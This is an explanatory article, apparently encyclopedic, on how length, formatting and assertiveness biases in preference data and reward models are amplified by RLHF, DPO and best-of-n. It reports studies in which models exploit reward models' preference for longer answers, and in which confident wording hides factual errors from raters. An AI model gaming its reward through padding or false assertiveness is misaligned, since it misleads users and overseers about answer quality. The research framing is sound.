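# Length, formatting and assertiveness biases in human preference data and reward models

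## How preferences become a training signal

Length, format and assertiveness biases are systematic tendencies in how people and models judge text written by language models. A biased judge prefers the answer that is longer, has more headers and bullet points, or sounds more confident, even though it is no more correct than the alternative. Developers use large numbers of these judgments to train language models and to rank them against one another, so a bias that changes the outcome of a few comparisons in a hundred can become a habit of the trained model. By 2023, several research groups had noticed, for example, that answers grow longer after this kind of training.

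In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

### From comparisons to scores

In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt, such as a question about how to descale a kettle, and records which is better. The entry contains the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice, but not the reason for it. If one rater rejects an answer because it recommends the wrong amount of vinegar and another rejects it because it lacks headings, their entries are identical. A collection of such entries is called preference data. Sometimes the rater is a language model, called an LLM judge.

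*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model that made the method widely known. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. To save time, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to a prompt at once, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers yielded 36 pairs. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

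Preference data cover only the answers that someone has compared, while training needs a verdict on any answer the language model might write. The reward model supplies it. This is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links the numbers to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

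P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted probability that A wins depends only on the difference between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 0.2 gives 55%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

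Training adjusts the network until the formula gives the recorded choices as high a probability as possible. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the best fit recovers exactly the scores behind those choices, if the formula holds and the comparisons represent the raters' true choice probabilities. An exact fit therefore also reproduces the raters' biases. If they pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, a perfect fit scores the longer one 0.2 higher, and more data of the same sort will only estimate that difference more precisely.

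### Training against the scores

RLHF starts from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, a general language model that developers have trained further to imitate good answers. For InstructGPT, the contractors wrote those answers. Developers then train the SFT model to produce answers that score higher, but they have to limit how far it shifts, because a reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble the ones it learned from. Beyond a certain point, the language model's scores can keep rising while its answers get worse, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls overoptimization.

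Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The quantity that training tries to raise is

average reward − β × KL(trained model, SFT model)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of giving an answer and the SFT model's. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a large β keeps the trained model close to the SFT model, while a small one lets the scores dominate.

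Two reinforcement learning algorithms are commonly used to train a language model on the reward model's scores. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a small update makes the answer more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. A separate network estimates the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use that network. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. With the same reward model and the same penalty, the two algorithms optimize the same objective.

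Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the exact solution to the penalised objective, given in the next part of this section, to express the reward in terms of the trained model. If a model is the ideal result of training on some reward, that reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for an answer to the SFT model's, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so this term cancels. A developer can then train the language model directly to raise the probability of each recorded winner relative to the loser, with the SFT model as the baseline. A preference for longer answers in the data therefore enters the language model without passing through a reward model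 that a researcher could inspect first.

Best-of-n involves no further training. The SFT model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. A larger n has much the same effect as a smaller β, raising the score but moving the output further from the SFT model's ordinary behaviour. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) studies this trade-off.

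### How a small skew grows

The exact solution that DPO exploits also shows what optimisation does to a slight preference. For a given prompt, the model that best satisfies the penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the SFT model) × exp(reward / β)

Suppose two answers are equally correct and contain the same information, but one is longer. Because raters lean towards length, the longer answer scores 0.2 higher, which corresponds to a 55% preference. If the SFT model produces the two equally often and β is 0.1, the longer answer's odds rise by a factor of exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4. Of the two, the trained model then produces the longer answer about 88% of the time, although raters preferred it only 55% of the time.

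The result depends heavily on β and on how often the SFT model wrote the longer answer to begin with. With the score gap held at 0.2, the formula gives these shares for the longer answer:

| β | Longer answer starts at 50% | Longer answer starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 93% |

The trained model reproduces the raters' own split only in the first row, and only when it starts from an even split. Xiao and colleagues treat any departure from the raters' split as a defect of the algorithm. In their more extreme example, with β = 0.1, an answer that the reward model prefers 70% of the time ends up with a share above 99%. They add that a β below 1 may help in practice, because real reward models are imperfect and β rescales their scores. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards.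 Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

Best-of-n sampling also enlarges the skew. With the same two answers, each equally likely to be sampled, it picks the longer one unless all n samples are the shorter one. The longer answer is therefore picked 75% of the time for n = 2, 87.5% for n = 3 and 94% for n = 4. The size of the reward gap doesn't matter here, so a gap of 0.002 would have the same effect as one of 0.2. The scores of real answers differ for many other reasons, so a tiny gap due to length would decide only the near-ties.

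*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, but its central result holds for any measurable trait of an answer. Under the exact solution, a trait becomes more common precisely when it is positively correlated, among the SFT model's own answers, with exp(reward / β). Best-of-n follows a similar rule, with an answer's rank in place of the exponential. On this account, optimisation can amplify a leaning in the reward but cannot create one, so the leaning comes from the comparisons or from the fitting of the reward model. Optimisation also has little room to change how often a trait appears if the SFT model almost never or almost always shows it.

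The table gives the shares for the exact solution. PPO only approximates that solution, and developers often stop training early, so the trained model's shares fall somewhere between the SFT model's and those in the table, but the shift is in the same direction.

Amplification is not a fault in itself. Rafailov and colleagues remark that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model that repeats it in half of its answers. Similarly, if 55% of raters prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one, the model should give the accurate answer nearly always. Xiao and colleagues consider questions where the proportions matter, such as what share of a restaurant chain's customers would like a vegan dish. For the accuracy of answers, Rafailov and colleagues' view seems right. Whether 88% is a success or a failure therefore depends on what the 0.2 represents.

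### Bias and legitimate preference

People may prefer longer, tidier or more assertive answers because these features make the answers more useful, so the fact that such answers win more comparisons is not by itself evidence of bias. A longer answer can hold more information, as Singhal, Xu and colleagues acknowledge in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length in RLHF. A numbered list can make a procedure easier to follow. Confident wording is useful when the writer has good grounds for confidence. For example, a reader who asks for the boiling point of water gains nothing from "I'm not entirely sure".

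A preference is a bias if it remains when correctness and content stay the same. Length bias is such a preference for longer answers, and format bias is one for lists, headers, bold text or emojis. Assertiveness is how confidently an answer is worded, whatever its accuracy, and its opposite is hedging, or wording that expresses uncertainty. An assertiveness bias is a preference for the more confident of two equally accurate answers. In the kettle example, a researcher might pad a good answer with a restatement of the question and a closing summary. Raters who prefer the padded version show length bias, but preferring a longer answer is reasonable if the extra sentences warn the reader to rinse the kettle before using it again.

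Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if, once the prompt and all the answer's other features are known, it gives no further information about the answer's true quality. They concede that this definition is conservative, because length often occurs alongside other good qualities and can therefore count as legitimate. They also hold that preference data alone cannot fully determine which features cause quality and which merely accompany it. Telling them apart requires building matched pairs or using correct answers from outside the data.

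The test is clearest for length. Formatting is harder to judge because a list can help a reader even when the words stay the same, so preferring it when the content is fixed is not necessarily a mistake. The preference is suspicious when the formatting doesn't help the reader, as when a one-sentence reply is broken into three bullets. For assertiveness, the harm depends on whether the answers are correct. Choosing the firmer of two correct answers does little harm. But if both are wrong, the hedged one at least warns the reader, and preferring the firmer one rewards the model for sounding more reliable than it is.

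### Why raters might lean on surface cues

The most likely reason raters favor long, confident answers is that length and tone are easier to judge than accuracy. To check a date or a dosage, a rater has to find a source and compare it with the answer. The same rater can see that one answer is twice as long without reading either, and can pick up the tone from the first sentence. These cues have some value in human writing, because people who know a subject tend to write more about it and with more confidence, but a language model can produce long, confident answers whether or not the facts are right. Confident wording may also cause raters to miss some errors even when they look for them.

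Annotators' working conditions can add to these biases. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine answers per prompt, and because they had not written most of the prompts, they had to guess what the user needed. For training data, Ouyang and colleagues instructed them to put helpfulness first when it conflicted with other aims, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only for the final evaluation.

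All this is plausible, but it has not been shown to be the cause. The nearest theoretical treatment is in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, where Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that a preference label records someone's judgment under particular conditions and does not directly measure quality. They suggest that strain at work may change what raters notice and reward, a hypothesis they leave for others to test. Their concern is stress and distress, not length or tone, but part of their argument applies to any source of bias. Random errors cancel out as the data grow, while errors in the same direction remain.

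Modest inattention is enough to produce the 55% in the worked example. Suppose half of the raters compare two equally good answers carefully and split evenly between them, while the other half skim and choose the longer answer 60% of the time. The longer answer then wins 55% of the comparisons overall. Hiring ten times as many raters of the same kind would only make that figure more precise.

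## Longer answers after training on preferences

OpenAI researchers ran into the problem in 2020, two years before InstructGPT, when they used RLHF to teach language models to summarize Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes a task that limited summaries to between 24 and 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). About 80 contractors compared the summaries in pairs. According to OpenAI's own account of the project, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, the contractors tended to prefer the longer summary, and the trained models ended up writing summaries as long as the limit allowed.

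The researchers then estimated how much of their success came from length. In 70% of comparisons, the contractors chose a summary by the trained model over the one that the post's author had written. To find out what that figure would be at equal length, the researchers fitted a formula much like the Bradley-Terry model to the recorded choices:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A's writer − strength of B's writer) + c × log(length of A / length of B)

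The fit gives a strength for each writer, human or model, and a value for c, which measures how much the raters reward length. When two summaries have the same length, the last term is zero and the rest of the formula gives the length-controlled preference, which was 65%. By the same method, length accounted for about a third of the gap between RLHF and supervised training.

This correction removes the benefit of extra coverage as well as the benefit of padding, so the 65% figure includes no credit for what longer summaries add.

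The 48-token limit also gave the models' answers little room to get longer. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework in which LLM judges stand in for human raters, Dubois, Li and colleagues allowed up to 300 tokens, and answers to everyday instructions more than doubled in length. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters. Best-of-16 sampling raised the average to 570 and PPO to 637. (The paper gives the last figure in tokens, but that would exceed the 300-token limit.) When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model named all five in one sentence, while the PPO model wrote a numbered list with an explanation of each. With human raters, the win rate against a fixed OpenAI model rose from 44% to 55%. Dubois and colleagues examined whether this gain came from better facts and reasoning or only from a different style, and the major difference they found was length.

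### How much of the reward gain is length

Singhal and colleagues studied that question later in 2023 with Llama-7B, a language model from Meta with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They trained it with PPO on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange technical forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the winner. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of chat replies written by a language model, with no human judgments. In each pair, the model wrote one reply after an instruction to be, for example, unhelpful, and that reply counts as the loser.

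PPO raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The reward rose too, but because the reward models scored long answers higher, the increase could have come from better answers at a given length or simply from longer answers.

To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide, so that all answers of 100 to 119 tokens, for instance, went together. In each bucket b they subtracted the SFT model's average reward from the PPO model's. They then averaged the differences, weighting each by n_b, the number of answers in the bucket:

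non-length reward gain = Σ n_b × (PPO reward in b − SFT reward in b) / Σ n_b

Suppose 100-token answers score −0.5 and 200-token answers score 0.3, whichever model writes them. If the SFT model writes mostly short answers and the PPO model mostly long ones, the PPO model's average reward is much higher, but the gain within each length bucket is zero.

On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but only by about 0.02 among answers of similar length. This smaller gain was 2.0% of the total, calculated before rounding, compared with 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack.

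The 2.0% for WebGPT is somewhat uncertain because few answers after PPO were as short as the SFT model's, so few length buckets held enough answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with β at 0.12 instead of 0.04, which kept the trained models closer to their starting points. The non-length share was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is based on a much smaller total gain, 0.20, but length still explains more than four fifths of it.

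### A reward that ignores the words

In the most striking of their experiments, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |len / L − 1|

Here len is the length of the answer and L is a target length, which they set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly the target length scores 1 and one of half that length scores 0.5, regardless of content. They ran PPO with this reward and had simulated judges from *AlpacaFarm* compare the resulting models' answers with the SFT model's on 500 prompts per dataset.

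| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length, normal PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average length, length-only PPO | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length (normal PPO) | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over SFT, normal PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, length-only PPO | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

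With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the differences between normal and length-only PPO could easily be due to chance. PPO with a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons did not do measurably better than PPO with a formula based only on response length.

The other rows of the table suggest that the judges were not merely counting tokens. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers were just 18 tokens longer than the SFT model's, and they won 56% of comparisons. The longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. PPO with the length-only reward thus improved the answers in some way that choosing longer ones did not. Removing the penalty for moving away from the SFT model made the length-only answers longer still on WebGPT and RLCD, at 167 and 163 tokens, and their win rates fell to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues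 suspect, but did not test, that the penalty discourages repetitive text, which the SFT model would rarely write, so the trained model has to reach the target length with fuller descriptions.

### Tracing the bias to the reward model

Singhal and colleagues next tried to stop answers from growing longer by altering PPO. They raised β, rescaled the rewards, subtracted a penalty for length, or kept overlong answers out of the updates. Where training succeeded, the answers were still longer than the SFT model's and earned less reward than normal PPO's. The length penalty and the exclusion of long answers often prevented the reward from rising at all. On WebGPT, though, rescaling the rewards cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges still preferred these answers to normal PPO's 49% of the time.

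No change to PPO removed the growth in length, so the researchers examined the reward models and the comparisons used to train them. The comparisons favor longer answers only mildly: always picking the longer answer matches the recorded label 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. To measure how strongly the reward models favor length, the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and computed the correlation between length and score. A correlation of 1 means that score rises with length in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The correlations averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

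The two sets of numbers measure different things, so the second is not simply a larger version of the first. The correlation between length and score depends on what else affects the score. A reward model that had learned only a preference for longer answers would have a correlation near 1, even if that preference were very weak. The WebGPT model was close to this, as it picked the recorded winner in 61.5% of held-out comparisons, about six percentage points more often than a rule based only on length.

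To find out how this happens, Singhal and colleagues trained each reward model for five passes over its data and tracked its scores on every comparison. They defined the model's confidence in a comparison as the score of the recorded winner minus the score of the loser, averaged over all passes but the first. For most comparisons the confidence stayed near zero, which means that the model had learned little from them. When they grouped the comparisons by confidence, the share won by the longer answer rose almost linearly with confidence. The longer answer had usually won when the model was confidently right, and the shorter answer had usually won when it was confidently wrong.

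Singhal and colleagues conclude that a reward model may learn mostly from a small number of easy, length-driven comparisons and little from the rest. But any model that relies on length will be confident about pairs that clearly differ in length, so that confidence alone doesn't show that the easy comparisons caused the reliance. Their follow-up experiment also counts somewhat against this explanation. When they trained new reward models on the roughly half of the data that had produced low confidence, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. On Stack it fell from 0.55 to 0.31, but accuracy also dropped, from 70% to 59.5%.

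Balancing the data is a more direct test. The researchers grouped comparisons by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of ten tokens, and discarded comparisons within each group until the longer answer won as often as it lost.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is the recorded winner | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
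| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation of length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the length preference but left the reward model's accuracy barely above chance. On Stack, balancing worked as hoped: accuracy fell by eight points but stayed well above chance, and PPO with the balanced model produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's. The judges preferred these answers to normal PPO's 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward hardly changed, even though the balanced data no longer favored longer answers overall.

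A reward model that stops using length will lose some accuracy if the held-out comparisons also favor longer answers. Balancing the data also shrinks the training set, which may explain part of the drop. But some of the drop probably comes from losing real information about quality. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the data lowered both the correlation with length and the overall accuracy, and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters had favored the longer answer.

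Singhal and colleagues also added comparisons in which an answer to the right question beats a good answer to a different question. These comparisons were unrelated to length, but on WebGPT they lowered the correlation between reward and length to 0.35 and raised accuracy slightly, to 62.5%. Even the losing answers from the original data were winners in these pairs, so the reward model had to learn whether an answer addressed its prompt. On WebGPT the PPO answers then averaged 139 tokens, and the judges liked them about as well as those of normal PPO.

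Two further results suggest that the longer answers come from the preference data. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness comparisons, where a brief refusal often wins. Its scores correlated at about −0.3 with length, and PPO did not lengthen the answers. DPO, which uses no separate reward model, did lengthen answers on all three original datasets, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT.

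### How far the 2023 result reaches

The simulated judges are a weak point because LLM judges tend to favor longer answers. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this and put less weight on the win rates than on the rewards. The bucket analysis uses no judge, so judge bias cannot explain the 2.0%. But that bias could have helped the length-only model match normal PPO, and human judges might have found a difference between the two.

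Human raters might have shown the same bias. In *AlpacaFarm*, the simulated judges agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, while another human rater agreed with that majority 66% of the time. The crowdworkers and the simulated judges both preferred longer answers. Dubois and colleagues listed the crowdworkers' preference as a limitation and noted that the 13 crowdworkers, recruited through an online marketplace, may not represent others.

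The small size of the models is a more serious concern. The experiments used Llama-7B, and to save memory the researchers updated only a small set of added parameters during PPO. They also trained reward models on a 13-billion-parameter Llama and found only marginally higher accuracy, but they did not report whether these larger models relied less on length.

Of the three datasets, only WebGPT consists of people's judgments of model answers. Forum upvotes reflect quality, but also which answers were posted first and who was reading, and the RLCD labels record which instruction a language model had received. The claim that length dominates what reward models learn from human raters therefore rests on one noisy dataset, on which the standard reward model was right only 61.5% of the time.

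Stack is the exception in nearly every test. Singhal and colleagues attribute its higher non-length share partly to the SFT model, whose answers were already too close to the length limit to grow much. They add that technical questions may depend more on features other than length. The second explanation fits the balancing result, since a reward model can use other features only if it learns them from the data.

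The quality of the raters' work may also help explain why length accounted for about a third of the improvement over supervised training in OpenAI's 2020 summarization study, but 85% to 98% of the reward gain on WebGPT. For the 2020 study, OpenAI trained its contractors closely and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. A reward model seems likely to rely on length most when it can learn little else from the comparisons, although no one has tested this by varying the quality of the raters' work. The two results also differ because the 2020 estimate was based on human choices and the WebGPT result on reward scores, and because a 48-token limit held length down in 2020.

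Some of what the buckets count as an effect of length is better content. One WebGPT prompt asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO model correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then spent several sentences explaining why a magnet does not work on glass, cups, salt or sand. The PPO answer is better but far too long, and comparing average rewards at a given length cannot separate the effect of its correctness from the effect of its length.

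### Length in newer training runs

Reward models still favor longer answers, despite larger models, better preference data and different algorithms. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and score for a standard reward model, even though its 80,000 training comparisons contained no explicit preference for longer answers. The Chinese company MiniMax had the same problem while training a commercial model. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that reward models built from language models gave higher scores to longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Testing and correcting the reward models before training often did not stop the bias from returning once reinforcement learning began, so MiniMax monitored length throughout and recalibrated the reward model whenever the model being trained started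 to exploit the bias.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to Singhal and colleagues' experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, with GRPO on prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, using a recent open reward model to score its answers. They then tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests graded by an LLM judge. Training doubled the average answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens and raised the score from 77.2 to 90.6. A variant that reduces the reward for answers that are long compared with others sampled for the same prompt scored 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens.

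In WebGPT, by contrast, almost none of the reward gain remained once length was held constant. Here the model improved just as much without writing longer answers, so the reward model must have picked up something besides length. The extra thousand tokens were a by-product of training, and the model did not need them for its score. They hurt the smaller Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval, another benchmark with an LLM judge, where normal GRPO nearly tripled the length of the answers, from 737 to 1,993 tokens, and the score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

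### How wordy current chatbots are

None of these experiments tested the chatbots that people use, whose developers may well correct for length before release. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, January 2026) introduced YapBench, a test of 76 models on 304 prompts that need only a very short answer. Sixty prompts are empty or unclear, such as a row of punctuation marks, and call for a short request to clarify. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or one command. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that is still correct and clear. For "Who wrote 1984?", that answer is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters.

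A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond that minimum, excluding formatting marks and hidden reasoning. The overall YapIndex is the average of the median scores for the three kinds of prompt, so a few very long answers have little effect.

| Model | YapIndex | Unclear input | Single fact | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
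| gpt-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| claude-opus-4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| gpt-4o | 167 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| gemini-3-pro-preview | 226 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| claude-sonnet-4.5 | 285 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 426 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 |
| glm-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

A model in the middle of the ranking wrote about 270 characters, or three or four sentences, more than needed. On code prompts, much of the excess was headings and explanations around a single command. Some of the oddest answers were to unclear prompts. Given only the number 42, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the atomic number of molybdenum and the baseball player Jackie Robinson before asking what the user wanted.

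The most concise model in the test, gpt-3.5-turbo, dates from 2023. Among the 57 models with a known release date, Borisov and colleagues find a slight upward trend in wordiness, but this is weak evidence of a steady increase. The correlation is 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation, and a correlation of that size would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

Output has grown faster on benchmark questions. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites figures from the research institute Epoch AI showing that average output on such questions has grown about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These questions are often hard, and longer working can help to solve them. YapBench leaves out both the hard questions and the hidden working, so the two trends may differ.

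YapBench tested only models from 2025 or earlier, without the standing instructions that developers add in their own apps, which can ask for brevity. Its minimum answers are very strict. In one example, the baseline for the freezing point of water is "0", so "0°C" counts as too long. The test also doesn't identify why answers run long. OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo on human preferences too, so preference training alone does not make a model long-winded on simple questions.

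Developers' later choices evidently matter a great deal. Z.ai's glm-4.5 was the wordiest of the 76 models, with a YapIndex of 1,427, and a version of glm-4.6 was second at 931. Their successor, glm-4.7, scored 66 and was the fourth least wordy.

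## Assertive answers and missed factual errors

Factual errors are harder to measure than length because someone has to find them. Preference data don't include raters' reasons, so they can't show whether a rater overlooked a false claim or noticed it and didn't mind. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied both possibilities. They measured how much factual errors lower people's overall ratings, then tested whether confident wording makes people overlook the errors.

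### What a factual error costs in the overall rating

The 900 texts in the first study were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written reference texts from the original datasets. One group of crowdworkers checked every text for ten types of error, including refusing a reasonable request, going off topic, repetition, stating something false (a factuality error) and misrepresenting the prompt (an inconsistency error). A different group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important.

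The researchers then used a Lasso regression to estimate how many points each type of error took off the overall rating:

overall rating ≈ baseline − Σ w_k × (1 if the text contains error k, otherwise 0)

Lasso penalizes large weights, so error types that predict little get a weight of exactly zero. Six of the ten types kept a weight above zero. Refusals lowered the rating most, while factuality and inconsistency errors lowered it much less.

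The penalty lowers the weights of rare errors most, which could distort this ranking, but it does not explain why factual errors had a lower weight than refusals. In the standard form of the method, and if error types occur independently, the penalty lowers each weight by α / (p(1 − p)), where p is the share of texts with the error and α is the strength of the penalty, here 0.01. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in about 6% of texts and refusals in about 2%, so the penalty lowered their weights by about 0.18 and 0.5 points respectively. Refusals still had the highest weight after this larger reduction.

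The quality of the error labels is a bigger worry. Crowdworkers agreed least about factual errors, with a coefficient of 0.64 compared with 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement. Factual errors, such as a false date, are harder to spot than refusals. The regression treats every error that the checkers missed as absent, which pulls the estimated weight toward zero. The first study therefore doesn't show whether raters noticed false claims and forgave them or never noticed them.

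The crowdworkers' general impressions may also have influenced their error labels. To test their attention, Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly rated these lower than the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. But they also marked more factual errors in them, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt, and an answer to the wrong question is no less likely to be true. The researchers suspect that raters first decide an answer is bad and then expect to find errors in it. If so, an answer that makes a good first impression may get less scrutiny.

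### Fewer reported errors in more confident answers

In the second study, Hosking and colleagues varied how assertive and complex the answers were by giving the models a hidden instruction, called a preamble, before each prompt. One preamble asked for a cautious, uncertain answer, as if the model did not know the topic, and another asked for an authoritative and persuasive one. Two more asked for very simple or very complex language, and a fifth set of answers had no preamble. The researchers dropped the human-written texts and added Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model trained with RLHF. This produced 1,500 answers, 300 for each condition. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated quality, marked errors, and judged how assertive and complex the answers were.

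A preamble might change how many errors an answer actually contains, so the researchers estimated the true rate by annotating 300 answers for each error type themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

| Condition | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
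| Low assertiveness | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No preamble | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| High assertiveness | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Low complexity | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| High complexity | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

In every condition, crowdworkers reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did. Among cautious answers, assertive answers and answers without a preamble, the researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive answers and the fewest in the cautious ones, while the crowdworkers reported the opposite. For every 100 factual errors the researchers found in each type of answer, the crowdworkers reported about 57 in cautious answers, 21 in answers without a preamble and 9 in assertive answers. Complexity affected the crowdworkers' reports of factual errors much less than assertiveness did.

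The crowdworkers' low numbers come partly from how the researchers combined votes. In the first study, four people judged each text and the majority decided, with a tie counting as half an error. If the second study did the same, an error that only one of the four noticed was not counted. Assuming that raters notice errors independently and never raise false alarms, reporting rates of 57%, 21% and 9% would mean that an individual rater notices about 55%, 30% and 19% of the errors. That drop is smaller than the one in the table, but still large.

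### Weaknesses in the comparison

The experts in this study are its three authors, who wrote the preambles and predicted the result. They could hardly judge blind, since a timid answer is easy to recognize, and Hosking and colleagues concede that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. If they had been stricter than the crowdworkers across the board, however, the gap would be about equally wide in every condition. Their bias could explain the pattern in the table only if they were stricter with assertive answers in particular.

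Their sample was also small. The percentages match counts of 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 answers without a preamble and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The last two conditions therefore differ by only two errors, and even the gap between 6 in 48 and 14 in 57 could be due to chance. This makes the evidence that assertive answers actually contain more errors weak. The crowdworkers' figures of 7.1% and 2.2% are more reliable because they come from several hundred answers.

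The cautious preamble also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the main analysis leaves out about a quarter of the cautious answers. If models refused the hardest requests, the remaining cautious answers would be to easier requests and have fewer true errors. Hosking and colleagues report that including the refusals doesn't significantly change their conclusions.

The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, and the researchers suspect that they had fewer errors because they made fewer claims. This would explain why the researchers' own error count fell, but it makes the crowdworkers' count harder to explain, because they reported more factual errors in these shorter answers.

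The main difficulty is that the preambles changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command model gave a recipe when it had no preamble. With the cautious preamble, it said that it knew little about sloe gin and described how ordinary gin is made. A rater might well mark that answer down for reasons other than tone. Given how crowdworkers treated answers to the wrong prompt, some of the extra factual errors they reported in cautious answers may be false alarms caused by a poor impression. The rates don't show whether crowdworkers marked the same answers as the researchers, so the study can't establish whether crowdworkers noticed more real errors in cautious answers or were just more suspicious of them. Either way, crowdworkers' reports of factual errors depend on tone and are least informative for confident answers.

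### Raters who have the correct answer

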